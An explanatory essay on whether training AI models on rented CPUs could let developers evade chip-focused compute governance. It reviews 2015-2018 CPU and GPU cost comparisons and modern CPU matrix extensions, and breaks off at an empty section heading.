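# Whether CPU-only cloud training weakens compute governance

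## What compute governance controls and why CPUs could matter

Compute governance is the practice of steering AI development by controlling, tracking or limiting the computing power it needs. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Much of this policy focuses on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips that fill AI data centres. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor inside every server, gets far less attention.

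A CPU can do the same arithmetic as a GPU, only more slowly, and cloud companies rent CPUs by the hour to almost anyone. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found that training a neural network on rented CPUs cost only two to three times as much as on rented GPUs. If the difference were still about that small for the models that worry governments, a scheme that covered only specialised chips would leave developers a practical way to avoid it.

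### Training and how to measure it

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model learns its behaviour from examples, and that when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

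Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second. For language models a rule of thumb gives a quick estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. Passing a token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP per parameter.

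For example, the larger version of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' paper, estimates 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. The rule should give a lower figure because it leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another.

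One can also calculate the figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. The European Commission's guidelines for developers of general-purpose models (2025) list both this hardware-based approach and an architecture-based one. The main Apertus run used around 6 million GPU hours, so each chip averaged about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly a third of its theoretical peak. Engineers call this share the utilisation.

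The total number of operations does not depend on the kind of chip. If the Swiss team had trained the same model on CPUs, the number of operations would have been about the same, but the time, electricity use and cost would have been different.

### How a CPU differs from an AI accelerator

Most of the operations in training are matrix multiplications. Each of a layer's thousands of units multiplies thousands of inputs by weights and adds up the products. Few of these multiplications depend on the result of another, so a chip that can do many of them at once has a large advantage.

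CPUs are designed for programs such as operating systems and databases, which work through long chains of steps where each step depends on the one before. According to the programming guide from NVIDIA, the leading designer of GPUs, a CPU runs one such chain, called a thread, as fast as possible, and can run a few tens of threads in parallel. It uses many of its transistors to store data on the chip for quick access and to control the flow of work. A GPU runs thousands of threads, each more slowly, and uses more of its transistors for arithmetic.

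Google took specialisation further with its tensor processing unit, or TPU. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a CPU loads values from memory and stores the result back for every calculation, which can limit its speed. A TPU has a grid of multipliers (128 by 128 in older versions, 256 by 256 in newer ones) that pass results directly to one another, so it does not access memory during the matrix multiplication. It cannot run general software such as a word processor. GPUs used for AI, TPUs and similar chips are called AI accelerators.

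Accelerators also gain speed by using shorter numbers. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026), and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. CPU designers have borrowed some of these ideas. Recent Intel server processors and some Arm designs contain matrix extensions, which are circuits and instructions that multiply matrices inside the CPU core. CPUs and accelerators are therefore less distinct than they were ten years ago.

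Google Cloud, which rents out accelerators, says a GPU is an order of magnitude faster than a CPU on a typical training workload. That figure does not account for cost. Developers who do not own hardware rent cloud instances (servers or parts of servers) by the hour, and instances with GPUs cost more. If a GPU instance were ten times as fast as a CPU instance and four times as expensive per hour, the same job would cost two and a half times as much on the CPU. The price gap can therefore be much smaller than the speed gap, and someone trying to get around a rule may care mostly about price, provided they can wait or rent more machines.

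### Why computing power looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued that computing power is a better target for regulators than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Computing power strongly affects what a model can do, and developers had for years been doubling the amount used for notable systems about every six months. It also has four properties that make control practical.

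- **It is detectable.** The AI supercomputers of 2024 held tens of thousands of chips and could draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households, in buildings the size of several football fields.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment. Algorithms spread by copying, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.
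- **It is countable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Nothing comparable exists for talent.
- **Few firms make it.** Epoch AI reports that TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce most of the fast memory.

Sastry and colleagues made this case for "AI chips", meaning high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI. Their first guardrail against overreach was to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from governance. This is sensible for most purposes, since few people want office servers to be registered. But the four properties fit CPUs less well, and the exemption could leave AI training on CPUs ungoverned.

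A hall of CPU servers uses power and shows up on satellite images, but so do data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that telling AI work from other work inside the building requires the owner's help. Counting CPUs is possible but not very informative, because banks, hospitals and online shops all run on them, and keeping CPUs from a particular user is hard for the same reason. Only the concentration of supply carries over from AI chips to CPUs, and only in part, because few companies design server CPUs but a great many people already own them. Sastry and colleagues also warn in a footnote that training on lower-quality hardware, or across many data centres, could undermine detectability if it became more viable.

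Four kinds of scheme draw on these properties:

- Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it.
- Cloud monitoring asks the companies that rent out computing power to know who their customers are and to report very large training jobs.
- Laws with compute thresholds impose duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a stated number of operations.
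- International limits, which so far exist only as proposals, would have states agree to restrict training and verify one another's compliance.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed rules and proposals of these kinds and found that they rely on technical abilities that nobody has demonstrated. Export controls, for example, rely on being able to stop a restricted buyer from assembling equivalent computing power out of many weaker chips. Ansari did not single out CPUs, but they are weak chips and very plentiful.

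### The assumption that CPUs are too inefficient to matter

The usual reason for setting CPUs aside is their inefficiency. In *AI Chips*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Khan and Mann (2020) estimated that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs for both training and running models. They equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's law, the historical doubling of the transistors on a chip roughly every two years. They concluded that training with CPUs would cost orders of magnitude more and that staying at the frontier would be "virtually impossible". In a companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) wrote that specialised designs were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary chips.

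The policy conclusion depends on where in this range the penalty falls. Khan and Mann gave $100 million as a possible cost of training a leading system. A tenfold penalty would raise this to $1 billion, which a determined state could pay. A thousandfold penalty would raise it to $100 billion, which probably no one in 2020 would have spent. For a model that costs $100,000 to train on accelerators, the same penalties give $1 million, which many organisations can afford, and $100 million. The 2015 and 2016 comparisons gave a factor of two to three, which is below the range.

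The claim was also about cutting-edge systems, so it does not rule out using CPUs for smaller ones. Khan and Mann thought CPUs could handle some simpler AI tasks, but expected them to become less useful as AI advanced.

In a more recent form of the assumption, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, so governance can focus on data centres. This may well be right about home computers, but a data centre can also hold thousands of CPU servers, and a regulator who looks there only for AI chips will miss them.

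### The case that ordinary hardware could matter

The fullest statement of the worry is Kirchner's *Compute governance* (2022), posted that March on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Kirchner noted that existing proposals all relied on the same simplifying argument, that advanced AI research requires leading-edge specialised hardware. Researchers did use such hardware, but Kirchner was unsure whether they needed it or merely found it convenient. The post was prompted by SLIDE, a training method that skips much of the usual arithmetic and whose inventors had reported faster training on a CPU server than on a GPU. Kirchner took that result at face value and worked out what it would mean for governance.

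Many existing scientific supercomputers run on CPUs, and restricting new AI chips does not affect hardware that a country has already installed. Kirchner estimated that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer without GPUs, could repeat the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, in under a week. The estimate assumes that the software would carry over without a problem, which Kirchner's post calls a strong assumption.

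Governing CPUs would also involve different companies. Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of specialised chips, whereas Intel and AMD dominate CPUs, and Intel also runs its own advanced factories. A scheme that relied on the cooperation of Nvidia and TSMC would therefore leave out Intel, a central supplier. The second-hand market is also much larger for ordinary hardware than for AI chips, and Kirchner thought it conceivable that bad actors would buy there to get round the restrictions. Resales are harder to track than manufacturers' shipments, so even a new rule on CPU sales would leave much of the existing stock in circulation.

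SLIDE matters to this argument only because it suggests that the gap could close. The supercomputers and second-hand servers exist with or without it, and an evader could use plain CPU training just as well if the cost penalty were small enough.

Kirchner judged that CPUs probably won't make a comeback. Paradigm shifts of this size are rare. Few researchers had adopted SLIDE in the years since its publication in 2019, while the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had spread through almost all of AI within about three years. SLIDE also needs networks in which each input activates only a small share of the units, which not every design does. And a method that works on one server may fail across a whole supercomputer; developers of the largest models were already struggling to maintain efficiency as they added GPUs. Kirchner still advised policymakers to watch for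 changes in hardware, and pointed out that CPUs could give regulators an additional means of control, since every system with AI chips also contains CPUs.

### Three different claims about CPUs

People who disagree about whether CPU-only training weakens compute governance are often arguing about different claims. The weakest claim is that CPUs can train a model. This is true, and Khan and Mann would not have denied it. A CPU performs the same multiplications and additions as an AI chip, and will finish training given enough time.

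A stronger claim is that CPUs can train a model at a tolerable price. Whether they can depends on how much more CPU training costs than training on accelerators, how large the model is and who is paying. If it cost three times as much, that would matter to a company with a choice of hardware, but it would hardly deter an intelligence service that cannot buy accelerators. If it cost a hundred times as much, most buyers could afford to train only fairly small models.

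The claim most relevant to policy is that CPUs can train models at the scale a given rule is meant to cover. A low price per operation on one server does not establish this, because a large run has to finish in months, so thousands of servers must train one model together and keep exchanging results over the interconnect, the network that joins them. The relevant scale also differs between rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an international scheme need only govern the moving frontier, where the largest training runs keep growing and a CPU fleet would have to grow with them. A rule that fixes a low limit on operations for decades is harder to maintain, because a much smaller fleet would be enough to break it.

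## The CPU and GPU cost comparisons of 2015 and 2016

The estimate that CPU training costs two to three times as much as GPU training comes from two papers written mainly at Stanford University. Both cover convolutional neural networks, then the usual design for recognising images, and base their costs on servers rented from Amazon. The comparison mattered in practice because, when the first paper appeared, Amazon rented out GPUs but Microsoft and Google did not, so their cloud customers could train only on CPUs. A developer cut off from accelerators by export controls would be in much the same position.

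### The argument over CPUs in 2014

Most researchers already trained their networks on GPUs, but large companies with plenty of ordinary servers were an exception. Google had built a training system that ran on tens of thousands of CPU cores, and *Project Adam* (Chilimbi, Suzue et al., 2014) described Microsoft's rival system. Microsoft's cluster held 120 servers, each with two Intel processors totalling 16 cores. Using 62 of these servers, the team trained a network with more than two billion connections in ten days. The network had fewer weights than connections, because a convolutional network uses the same weight for many connections. It picked the right category out of 22,000 for 29.8% of the test images. Google's best result had been 15.8%, and its main run had used 2,000 machines for a week.

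Chilimbi and colleagues objected to GPUs more because of limits on model size than because of price. GPUs worked well as long as a model fitted on the two to four cards inside one server. Beyond that, the cards computed so much faster than the network could carry data that they would either sit idle until updated weights arrived or get so far out of sync that training failed. Slower processors better matched the networks of the day. Even so, according to Microsoft's *On Welsh Corgis, Computer Vision, and the Power of Deep Learning*, machine-learning experts had told the team that synchronising many machines would make any such system too slow.

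Project Adam showed that a cluster of CPU servers could set a record, but it is weaker evidence on cost because the saving Microsoft advertised, 30 times fewer machines, was relative to another CPU system. A core of that generation could do 16 operations per clock cycle, so the 48 servers that did the training had a combined theoretical peak of about 22 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). Three of the following year's fastest GPUs would have had a combined peak close to that.

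### Turning a convolution into a matrix multiplication

People commonly put the GPU's advantage at about ten to one. In *Caffe con Troll*, Hadjis, Abuzaid and colleagues (2015) suspected that much of this advantage came from poor CPU software. They rebuilt the internals of Caffe, the most popular open-source program for convolutional networks, without changing its results.

The work centred on the convolutional layers, which take 70 to 90% of the running time. Such a layer slides small filters over a grid of numbers and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. For example, the second layer of AlexNet, the standard test network of the period, takes as input a grid of 27 by 27 positions with 96 numbers at each. The layer has 256 filters, and each covers a patch of 5 by 5 positions, so it has 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 weights. At every position, the program multiplies each number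 under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products.

A program that does this directly runs slowly. Caffe and many similar programs instead use a method called lowering, which has three steps:

1. The program copies every patch into a row of a large matrix. If the filter stays inside the grid, it fits in 23 × 23 = 529 positions, so the matrix has 529 rows of 2,400 numbers. The filters become the 256 columns of a second matrix.
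2. The program multiplies the two matrices. The result, 529 rows by 256 columns, holds the response of every filter at every position.
3. The program rearranges the result into a grid for the next layer. This step is called lifting.

Neighbouring patches overlap, so the first step copies most numbers many times, turning about 70,000 input numbers into 1.27 million in this example. The extra copying is worthwhile because programmers have spent decades making matrix multiplication fast. Other arrangements of the steps copy less at the start and do more work at the end, but Hadjis and colleagues found that picking the best arrangement improved the total running time by only about 5%.

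### Why one image at a time wasted the CPU

Training processes images in batches, and the standard batch for AlexNet was 256 images. Caffe lowered and multiplied the images one at a time. That made sense on a GPU, which had little memory, because in 32-bit numbers one lowered image takes about 5 megabytes in the example layer and a full batch takes 1.3 gigabytes. Caffe did the same on CPUs, where memory was plentiful and the procedure worked badly.

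A CPU multiplies large matrices quickly by cutting them into blocks that fit in its caches, the small, fast memories on the chip, and giving each core a share of the work. The matrix from a single image is too thin for this, so the blocks are too small to fill the caches and the cores spend their time waiting for data from main memory. When Hadjis and colleagues multiplied one image at a time, eight cores were four times slower than one. With all 256 images in a single matrix, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to four cores.

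Their version therefore lowers the whole batch first and then does one multiplication, with 135,424 rows in the example layer instead of 529. On an eight-core server, full training ran 4.5 times as fast as with the original Caffe.

The large multiplication was only part of the reason. *Omnivore* (Hadjis, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the follow-up to the first paper, breaks down the time for one training iteration on the same type of server. Caffe took roughly 16 seconds. Merging the multiplications saved about 2.2 seconds. Splitting the batch among the cores saved another ten seconds, because all the cores could then copy patches and do the other small jobs at the same time. Caffe had lowered the images one by one, which left most of the processor idle.

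Today's CPU benchmarks can greatly overstate the penalty for using CPUs if they run standard software. An organisation with a strong reason to use CPUs could pay engineers to make that software more efficient.

### The price comparison in *Caffe con Troll*

Hadjis and colleagues ran AlexNet for ten iterations on each of several Amazon servers and compared the average times. They also checked that the old and new programs gave the same output to within 0.1%. The table gives speeds relative to Caffe on the GPU server. The last column is calculated from the listed prices and the new program's speed.

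| Amazon server | Price per hour | Speed with Caffe | Speed with Caffe con Troll | Cost of the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g2.2xlarge (one GPU) | $0.47 | 1.00 | about 1.00 | 1 |
| c4.4xlarge (one CPU, 8 cores) | $0.68 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| c4.8xlarge (two CPUs) | $1.37 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 2.9 |

For the smaller CPU server, the price ratio is 0.68 / 0.47 = 1.45, and dividing by the relative speed gives 1.45 / 0.53 = 2.7. Hadjis and colleagues give nearly the same figure, 2.6, and call it "far smaller than one order of magnitude", the penalty usually associated with CPUs. The original Caffe does have a penalty that large, since 1.45 / 0.12 is about 12. Better software alone therefore cut the cost of using a CPU from about 12 times the GPU cost to less than 3 times. Amazon's discounted spot prices, which vary with demand, gave similar ratios.

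The rest of the speed gap came from the hardware. The GPU server had a peak of 1.3 TFLOP/s and the smaller CPU server 0.7, a ratio of 1.86, and the GPU server also trained 1.86 times as fast.

### *Omnivore* and the forecast that CPUs would catch up

The second paper repeated the comparison a year later, timing 40 iterations after ten warm-up iterations, and added tests on several machines at once. It also included TensorFlow, then Google's new training program, which was as slow as Caffe on a single CPU.

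Hadjis and colleagues explained the result in terms of peak speed. The CPU in the smaller server had 8 cores running at 2.9 billion cycles per second, and each core could do 32 operations per cycle, for a total of 742 billion operations per second. The figure of 32 depends on SIMD, a feature that here lets one instruction work on eight numbers at once. In the convolutional layers, Caffe reached 18% of the CPU's peak and 53% of the GPU's. Their own system, Omnivore, used the CPU less wastefully and reached 56% and 54%, so both chips ran at about the same fraction of their peak speed.

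The listed prices had risen to $0.65 an hour for the GPU server and $0.84 for the smaller CPU server, and the CPU now ran at 0.57 times the GPU's speed. The CPU server therefore cost 0.84 / 0.65 = 1.29 times as much per hour, and 1.29 / 0.57 = 2.3 times as much for the same work. Hadjis and colleagues report 2.1, the figure implied by the two chips' peak speeds. The server with two CPUs did worse than in the first paper, running at 0.83 times the GPU's speed for $1.68 an hour, so the same work cost 3.1 times as much as on the GPU. Its extra cores were on a second chip, and some layers, limited by memory, could not use them fully.

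A full training run for AlexNet takes roughly half a million iterations. The CPU server, at four seconds per iteration, would have taken 23 days and cost about $470. The GPU server would have taken 13 days and cost about $205. A research group could easily have afforded the extra $265, and might have been more bothered by the extra ten days.

For the multi-machine test, Hadjis and colleagues compared nine CPU servers with nine GPU servers, each of which held four GPUs and cost $2.60 an hour. The GPU cluster was 3.1 times as expensive per hour but completed iterations 5.6 times as fast, so the CPU cluster cost 1.8 times as much per iteration. The GPU cluster reached the same accuracy only five times as fast, so training to that accuracy cost about 1.6 times as much on the CPU cluster. Based on peak speed alone, the GPU cluster should have been 6.6 times as fast. The network reduced this advantage,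 much as Chilimbi and colleagues had warned, although the effect was modest at this cluster size.

Hadjis and colleagues end their appendix on costs by predicting that CPU training "may indeed catch GPUs relatively soon". The number of values that a SIMD instruction could handle had doubled in each of the last four generations of Intel CPUs. Further doublings looked likely, because wider instructions need only proportionally more power and chip area, whereas the power needed for a higher clock speed rises with its cube. The forecast was reasonable, since one more doubling at the same price would have almost closed the 2.1-fold gap if GPUs had not improved. Hadjis and colleagues also pointed out that an organisation with other uses for its CPUs might already find them cheaper than GPUs, because it could spread the purchase cost over all of its work.

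### What the measurements can support

Ten iterations are enough for this cost estimate. Every iteration does the same arithmetic, the times varied by less than 5%, and the CPU program needed no more iterations than the GPU program to reach a given accuracy, so a longer run would have given much the same ratio.

The size of the network is a more serious limit. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, and one iteration takes about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP, so half a million iterations take roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Training the Swiss language model Apertus took about eight million times as much compute. A model as small as AlexNet fits on one server, and nearly all of its work can be split among processors without much communication. Neither paper tested a network too large for a single machine.

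The choice of GPU also made the CPUs look better. Amazon's server used one of the two GPUs on a GRID K520 board, with a peak of 1.2 to 1.3 TFLOP/s. The first paper lists Nvidia's K40 at 4.29 TFLOP/s, and the second mentions the Titan X at 7. The comparison was fair for someone choosing between those Amazon servers, which was its purpose, but it was less informative about GPUs in general. If Amazon had offered a Titan X, with 5.4 times the speed of the K520, at twice the price, the relative cost of CPU training would have risen from 2.7 to about 7.

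Neither chip had circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication. Both used general arithmetic units, which is why their peak speeds were within a factor of two of each other. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained matrix units in 2017 and Intel's server CPUs only in 2023.

The experiments also used few machines. The largest CPU cluster had 33 servers with a combined peak of 24.5 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of what each GPU in the Apertus run sustained on average. Hadjis and colleagues tried to rent 33 GPU servers for comparison, but Amazon did not have enough available. Coordinating even 33 CPU machines slowed each iteration. An iteration took 6.7 times as long when all the machines worked on each batch together as when each worked on its own batch and sent in updates independently. The independent method needed 1.8 times as many iterations, and the best setting was a compromise with four groups of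 machines. These results do not show how well thousands of CPU servers would work together.

However, the published CPU results were not the best that the hardware could do. Hadjis and colleagues had also written a version that merged the three steps of lowering into one, which improved performance by up to 60% in early tests, but they left it out of their published comparison.

What has lasted from both papers is the rule behind the numbers:

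cost of a run = total operations × price per second / (peak speed × utilisation)

If good software brings both chips to about the same utilisation, they differ only in how much peak speed a dollar buys. In 2015, a dollar an hour rented 2.8 TFLOP/s (1.3 / 0.47) on Amazon's GPU server and 1.0 TFLOP/s (0.7 / 0.68) on its CPU server. The ratio is 2.7, the same as the measured one.

The penalty for using CPUs therefore grows whenever GPU makers improve speed per dollar faster than CPU makers do. The factor of two to three applied to one pair of products at one time.

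### How quickly the result aged

By 2017 Google was renting out GPUs as well, and for a few months its CPUs seemed cheaper for training. In July a server with one K80, a common GPU of the time, cost $0.745 an hour. A server with 64 virtual CPUs (a virtual CPU is usually half a core) cost $0.509, but Google could shut it down at any time and would always do so within 24 hours. Several small networks, including ones that recognised handwritten digits or classified film reviews, cost less to train on CPU servers rented on these terms than on the GPU. Servers with 16 virtual CPUs were the best value because the software could make little use of 64.

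The saving depended almost entirely on comparing discounted, interruptible CPUs with GPUs at full price. Google charged about five times as much for the same CPUs without the risk of interruption, and at that price they were no longer cheaper than GPUs. By November, Google had cut the price of the K80 server to about $0.50, and new software had made one common type of text network about seven times as fast on the GPU, though CPUs were still cheaper for some networks. In December, Google was offering GPUs on the same interruptible terms at half price, which made them cheaper than CPUs in every test.

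CPUs won more convincingly in October 2017 in *DAWNBench*, Stanford DAWN's public contest for the fastest and cheapest ways to train a model to a set accuracy. The cheapest entry for a model that answered questions about a text ran on 16 virtual CPUs and cost $5.78. Training the same model on a K80 GPU cost $6.87 but took less than eight hours, compared with almost 11 on the CPUs. CPUs could still compete on cost for some small models, at least against an older GPU.

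Results differed with newer GPUs. *The ISTI Rapid Response on Exploring Cloud Computing 2018* (Coffrin, Arnold and Eidenbenz, 2018) collected reports on cloud computing by scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. One team trained a network with 23 million parameters to recognise how radio signals encode information. A pass through the training data took 1,065 seconds on a server with 64 virtual CPUs and 22 seconds on one with four V100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU at the time. The servers cost $4.48 and $17.136 an hour, so each pass cost about $1.33 on the CPUs and $0.10 on the GPUs. Before rounding, the CPU cost was about 12.7 times the GPU cost, near the bottom of the range of 10 to 1,000 that Khan later gave for the cost advantage of specialised chips.

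Part of that factor probably came from software again. It is close to the penalty of 12 for the original, unoptimized Caffe in 2015. When the team switched off the GPU server's GPUs, its 32 virtual CPUs took 1,410 seconds. Twice as many virtual CPUs made training only a third faster, which suggests that the program, a standard combination of Keras and TensorFlow, left much of the processor unused. A tuned program might have reduced the penalty considerably.

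DAWNBench's final results, from April 2018, are harder to dismiss. One entry used Intel's optimised version of Caffe on 128 Amazon servers, each with 36 CPU cores, to train the image network ResNet50 in 3 hours and 26 minutes. A single server with eight V100s trained it to the same accuracy in 2 hours and 57 minutes, for $72.40. The CPU run used about 439 server-hours, so it would have matched that cost only if each server had rented for less than 17 cents an hour. Even at $0.84 an hour, Amazon's price two years earlier for a server with just eight cores, it would have cost $369, or five times as much. The actual difference must have been larger, though some of it came from spreading the job over so many machines to finish quickly.

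## What training costs on CPU and GPU servers today

By 2018 GPUs had pulled well ahead, and the Los Alamos team's radio-signal network cost nearly 13 times as much to train on CPUs as on GPUs. CPU makers have since added their own circuits for neural networks, so neither that figure nor the 2.6-fold gap of 2015 describes current hardware. On rented servers with the newer CPUs, the same training run costs somewhere between 6 and 25 times as much as on GPUs. The range is wide mainly because a CPU's actual training speed is much less certain than its theoretical maximum.

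### The cost formula

The formula behind the 2015 result still applies:

cost of a run = training compute ÷ (peak × utilisation) × price per second

The length of the run in seconds is the training compute divided by the speed the program achieves. The price per second is the hourly rent divided by 3,600.

For the same run on two kinds of server, the training compute cancels out:

CPU cost ÷ GPU cost = (GPU peak ÷ CPU peak) × (GPU utilisation ÷ CPU utilisation) × (CPU price ÷ GPU price)

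Peak speeds and prices are published, but utilisation has to be measured by timing a real program, so many comparisons leave it out. Doing so assumes that both chips reach the same share of their peak. That was true in 2016 of the system Hadjis and colleagues had tuned, but it usually overstates a modern CPU's performance, because its matrix circuits are much harder to keep supplied with data. For GPUs, utilisation of a third is realistic, since the Apertus run averaged about that. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of remote computing for self-driving cars, assumes 40%.

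### Matrix units and shorter numbers

GPUs moved ahead after 2016 mainly because Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices directly, and developers switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, shows the combined effect on the A100, Nvidia's 2020 data-centre GPU. The chip could do up to 20 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second (20 TFLOP/s), but more than 300 trillion when multiplying matrices in BF16, a 16-bit format. According to the textbook, CPUs rarely exceeded 1 TFLOP/s.

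Current hardware can compute with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, according to slides by the supercomputing researcher Jack Dongarra published by Argonne National Laboratory (2026). Shorter numbers are less exact, so a developer has to find out which parts of the training still work with them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix arithmetic in training its V3 model.

CPU makers followed with matrix extensions. Intel's AMX, which reached server chips in 2023, gives each core eight small two-dimensional registers, called tiles, and a unit that multiplies one tile by another. The central instruction in Arm's SME is instead an outer product, according to *SMEPilot* (2026), a study of running language models on CPUs with SME. The core multiplies every number in a column of one matrix by every number in a row of the other and adds the resulting grid to a running total.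 Apple's M4 was the first publicly available chip reported to have SME, and newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server processor also support it.

AMD, the other large maker of server CPUs, had no equivalent of AMX in its 2025 chips. That is likely to change. *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions bring an efficient AI-oriented instruction* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in June that the two companies now have a common matrix extension for their processors, called ACE. Until chips with ACE are common, two CPU servers can differ greatly in training speed.

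### How to calculate a CPU's peak

Three numbers are enough:

peak = cores × operations per core per cycle × cycles per second

Intel's Xeon 8580 is a server chip with 60 cores. Each of its AMX tiles holds 16 rows of 32 BF16 numbers. Multiplying two tiles produces a 16 by 16 grid of results, each the sum of 32 products, which takes 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 multiplications and as many additions. The AMX unit finishes this in 16 cycles, so it does 1,024 operations per cycle.

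Matrix arithmetic draws so much power that the chip has to slow down. *CUTEv2* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.3 billion cycles per second as the clock speed within the power limit, so the peak is 60 × 1,024 × 2.3 × 10^9 = 1.41 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 141 TFLOP/s. Using the highest advertised clock speed would give a figure that the chip cannot sustain.

Without AMX, the same core would use its vector instructions, which do 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers. The peak would fall by a factor of 16, to about 9 TFLOP/s.

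Nvidia's H100 GPU, introduced in 2022, has a 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOP/s, which is 7 times the Xeon's peak with AMX and 112 times its peak without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common claim that training a language model is 100 to 1,000 times faster on GPUs. This claim is about speed rather than cost, and it fits CPUs that lack matrix extensions or run software that uses them badly.

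### Why a CPU stays below its peak

How fast a processor can compute is limited by how quickly data reaches it from memory. The table lists each chip's peak 16-bit compute rate and its main memory bandwidth. The last column divides the compute rate by the bandwidth, which gives the number of operations the chip must do per byte of data to run at its peak rate.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations needed per byte |
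|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 153 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Intel Xeon 8580 | 141 | 0.36 | 394 |
| LX2 | 240 | about 4 | about 60 |

The GPU figures come from *Can the Cloud Drive?*. The Xeon's bandwidth follows from its eight memory channels, which each carry 8 bytes 5.6 billion times a second. The LX2 is the Chinese CPU in the LineShine supercomputer. Unlike the Xeon, it has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI accelerators use.

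Large matrices make the requirement easier to meet. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the multiplication does n/3 operations per byte. The Xeon needs matrices with about 1,200 rows to reach its required 394 operations per byte, and the H100 needs about 900 rows to meet its own requirement. The matrices in a large language model's layers are bigger than that, so slow main memory does not by itself rule out high utilisation on a CPU. Slow memory lowers utilisation more with small models and small batches, and in the steps between the multiplications, which do only a few operations on each number they fetch.

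The calculation also assumes that the program reads each number from main memory only once. In practice, it works on cache-sized blocks of data and has to reuse each block as often as possible before replacing it. *Space Filling Curves is All You Need* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) explains that the best libraries from Intel and other vendors adjust the data layout, the division of work among cores and the block size, and that the best settings vary. All three authors work at Intel, which would benefit if this tuning were easy.

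Data movement inside the core is a further bottleneck. With eight tiles, a program typically keeps four for running totals and loads two from each matrix. Those four loaded tiles hold 4,096 bytes and allow four multiplications, which take 64 cycles. The core therefore needs 64 bytes of new data per cycle, which is about the theoretical maximum its second-level cache can deliver. A GPU has far more storage next to its arithmetic units, so it can reuse each block longer.

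*High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (2026) shows how much time can be lost this way. The paper covers looking up database records without revealing which record the user wants, a task that also consists largely of matrix multiplication. A version built on a standard library kept the AMX units busy for only 22% of each batch. Neural network training has a different pattern of work, so that percentage does not apply directly, but the causes would be much the same.

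Ye and colleagues provide evidence closer to training. They designed a matrix unit that works while the rest of the core does other steps, which AMX allows only to a limited degree. In simulation, with a peak of 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, it ran a small Llama 3 language model 2.31 times as fast as a Xeon core with a peak of 4.6 trillion. The new unit cannot exceed its own peak, so the Xeon core reached at most 4 ÷ 2.31 = 1.7 trillion, or 38% of its peak. The same reasoning gives a limit of 55% for BERT, an older language model, and for ResNet-50, an image network.

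Those tests ran finished models rather than training them. They also rated each Xeon core at about 49 GB/s of memory bandwidth, but when all 60 cores work at once they share 358 GB/s, or about 6 GB/s each. Large caches and training's bigger batches make up for some of this shortfall, but 40% CPU utilisation on a language model would be a very good result, and 10 to 20% seems a safer guess for ordinary software.

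### The cost ratio on rented servers

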